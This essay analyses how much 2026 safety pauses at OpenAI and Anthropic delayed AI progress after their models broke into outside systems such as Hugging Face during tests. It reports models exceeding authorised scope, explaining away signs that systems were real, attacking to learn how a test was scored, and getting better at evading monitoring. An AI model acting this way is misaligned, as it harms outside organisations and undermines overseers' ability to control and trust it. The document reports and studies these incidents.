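On 21 July OpenAI said its own models had carried out that month's intrusion at Hugging Face. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had got into real systems during security tests. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case involving an Anthropic model. Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had also broken into an outside system, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

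Meta blamed an independent testing company for setting up the test wrongly. Anthropic also pointed to an outsider's mistake, and to its own reliance on a single layer of protection, but it thinks its models were at fault too. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, and they may have explained away signs that it was real, which Anthropic describes as motivated reasoning. It also describes them as reckless, meaning willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. A faulty set-up can't explain the British case, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

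OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' account of the company's technical report (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so it didn't monitor every model that was using tools. Researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' reasoning over six days at OpenAI's offices and concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

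Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic blames overconfident managers or a shortage of staff. A company can miss a warning because its managers are overconfident, nobody has time to look, or the alarm is badly designed, so missed warnings alone are not evidence of hubris.

Anthropic comes closest to describing a staff shortage. Its overloaded reviewers missed faulty training environments in the spring, and it suspects, but has not confirmed, that these environments helped cause the July incidents.

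### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI described its summer stoppages in two posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Most of the stoppages affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Date | Developer | What stopped | How long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
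| July | OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | Varied | A more limited way to run code, then workloads one by one |
| July to August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller runs under stricter controls |
| Summer | OpenAI | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The large run, while some small ones stayed on hold |
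| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules | At least 11 days for many workloads | Each workload once it met the rules |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Ended by 31 August | Both, with new safeguards |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning, with some environments still paused on 31 August |
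| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Both, on 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead on 17 November |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Planned for January |

Fortune (2026) reported that the pause OpenAI announced in August was the first time it had paused any AI development over safety. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its safety policy already committed it to pausing development when a model reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI would probably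 have stopped some work in August even without the Hugging Face incident, so the incident can't account for the whole delay.

The September pause had a clearer cause. A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI contained the incident, cut its training environments off from the internet and set teams of agents to look for remaining weaknesses. They found several, including previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training on 1 October.

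OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had seemed to be solving this problem. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement evidently didn't carry over reliably to the next version.

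### The models that came out anyway

OpenAI's list of releases and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) supply most of the dates below.

| Release | Developer | Model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | The day after Anthropic said some environments were still paused |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Six days after OpenAI restarted its large run |
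| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | During OpenAI's 11-day pause |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | During OpenAI's 11-day pause |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | During OpenAI's 11-day pause |
| October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | After the summer pauses |
| 26 October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | After training resumed |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Three weeks before Anthropic postponed pretraining |
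| 10–18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | After training resumed at OpenAI |
| 16 November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | After training resumed at OpenAI |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Nearly seven weeks after training resumed |

OpenAI released three models during a pause in training its most capable ones. A company can still sell models it has already trained during such a pause. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes the two as faster and cheaper models trained by methods similar to those used for GPT-6 Astra. The pause may still have delayed models that OpenAI had yet to finish.

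The same applies to the announcements OpenAI made in early September. Nine days after restarting its large run, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and two days after that it announced the Millennium Prize proof, as Axios reported. Nine days is too short for the restarted run to have contributed much, so most of the work probably happened before or during the pauses.

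The November models are better evidence, because the summer's events had more time to affect their developers. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier was therefore still advancing, although neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when she gave them real work from the organisation. Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

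OpenAI's own results also show continued progress. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The models were released 75 days apart.

### How much time the pauses cost

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. If both had stopped all progress at the frontier, the total delay would have been 25 days, equivalent to about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index at a rate of 15 points a year.

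The index isn't precise enough to show a difference that small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model a score of 166, while another Epoch AI page gives it 167. Re-estimating Gemini 3 Pro's score moved it by 0.9 points, a larger change than the two-week pause could have caused.

The scores show no loss of pace, but they are weak evidence. The trend line stood at 164.5 on 13 August, and extending it at 14 points a year gives about 165.3 on 3 September. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that day, scored slightly higher. Continuing the line to 17 November gives 168.2. A full 25-day delay would lower the expected score on that date to 167.2, but the uncertainty around a single model's score is several times as large as that difference.

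Matching the old trend also proves little if the underlying pace has risen. Suppose that without the pauses, the frontier would have advanced at 30 points a year from July. By 17 November, it would have gained about two points more than the old trend predicts for every 50 days at that pace. That extra gain is enough to hide the progress lost to both pauses.

The length of the pauses gives a rough upper limit on the delay. If OpenAI was ahead and a two-week pause set it back by two weeks, the frontier lost the full two weeks. Rivals have recently taken about three months to catch up, so they would not have reduced a delay that short by taking the lead. Anthropic had also paused some training that summer, so it was in no position to catch up unusually quickly.

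OpenAI probably lost less than that, because people could carry on with other research. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's postponement lost two or three days in six weeks, and at that rate a two-week pause would lose about a day. OpenAI's pause covered more than a single run, so it probably lost between a day and two weeks. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't estimate the delay in days.

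The cancelled release had a larger effect on customers. Assuming OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for its next flagship. Anyone willing to switch could use Claude Fable 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra arrived. But OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra, so withholding it from the public didn't move the frontier back.

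### The cost of the new safeguards

Some of the burden continues after a pause ends. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the activity it covers.

Suppose this applied to all of a developer's compute. The developer would need 1.2 times as many chips to do the same work, and if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the time lost would be:

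ln(1.2) / ln(15) = 0.067 years, or about three and a half weeks

That is an upper limit, because much of a developer's work doesn't need this monitoring. If it applied to a third of the compute, the loss would be about nine days. As long as the share stays the same, the developer loses this time once, not every year. The monitoring could still have slowed OpenAI as much as the two-week pause did, while attracting much less attention.

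OpenAI's monitoring rules could also cause more pauses. When the system raises its most serious kind of alarm, the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. More capable models may set off more of these alarms.

AI models may also get better at evading monitoring. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI safety document that reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading one kind of monitoring in some tests. If monitors miss bad behaviour, there will be fewer pauses even though the danger has increased, so a quiet year wouldn't prove that the problem had gone away.

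### Why the effect may come later

A pause in training affects models still in development, so some of the delay may not have appeared yet. The large run that OpenAI held back until 28 August was meant for future versions of Astra. If it contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra, any delay was over by 17 November. If OpenAI needed the run for a later model, the delay will show up in that model's release date. Anthropic's postponement can't have affected any model on sale in 2026, because the company won't begin the pretraining run until January.

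Safety problems have also continued since OpenAI resumed training. In October, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI says it has fixed every one that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified the fixes. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing their behaviour after the July incident. Any of these discoveries could lead to more repairs and pauses.

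On the other hand, repairs made now may prevent longer stoppages later, and AI may help researchers recover the lost time. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. If such models substantially speed up research, a few weeks lost in the summer will delay later capabilities less.

Independent investigations could make future pauses much longer. METR has called for outside researchers to trace the causes of serious incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. The Decoder reports that METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI resumed training 11 days after its September incident. If a law had required such an investigation first, the pause might easily have lasted several times as long.

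### Investigations in Washington

The incidents could have their largest effect through politics. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. But Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the disclosure can't have prompted it, though it may have given the FTC more to investigate.

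Congress reacted more directly. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Members of Congress were already promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, and Representative Greg Casar's office wrote to Anthropic about its incidents.

An ongoing inquiry doesn't limit training. It can take up managers' time and make a company more cautious, but it would probably cause a long delay only if it led to a law or order restricting development. President Trump opposes restrictions on AI, so a federal law is unlikely for now. Another serious incident could change that, just as accidents led to restrictions on nuclear power in Italy and gene therapy in the United States.

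### What evidence would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be each developer's monthly internal test scores, including those for unreleased models. If a pause caused only a brief interruption, scores would flatten and then catch up to their earlier trend. If the developer never made up the lost time, scores would rise as fast as before but reach each level later. If the new safeguards slowed all later work, scores would rise more slowly even after training resumed. METR has used such records to estimate how fast Anthropic is improving its models, so outsiders can study them if a company agrees.

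Planned release dates would help too, if companies recorded them before an incident. Researchers could then compare delays for models affected by a pause with delays for other models. They would also need to know what happened to the chips from a paused run, because a pause sets a company back much less if it uses them for other research than if they sit idle.

Public scores could reveal only a much longer delay. If the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will be about 177 on 1 July 2027, and a three-month delay would leave it between 173 and 174. A shortage of memory chips could cause the same gap, so attributing it to safety pauses would require the companies' own records.
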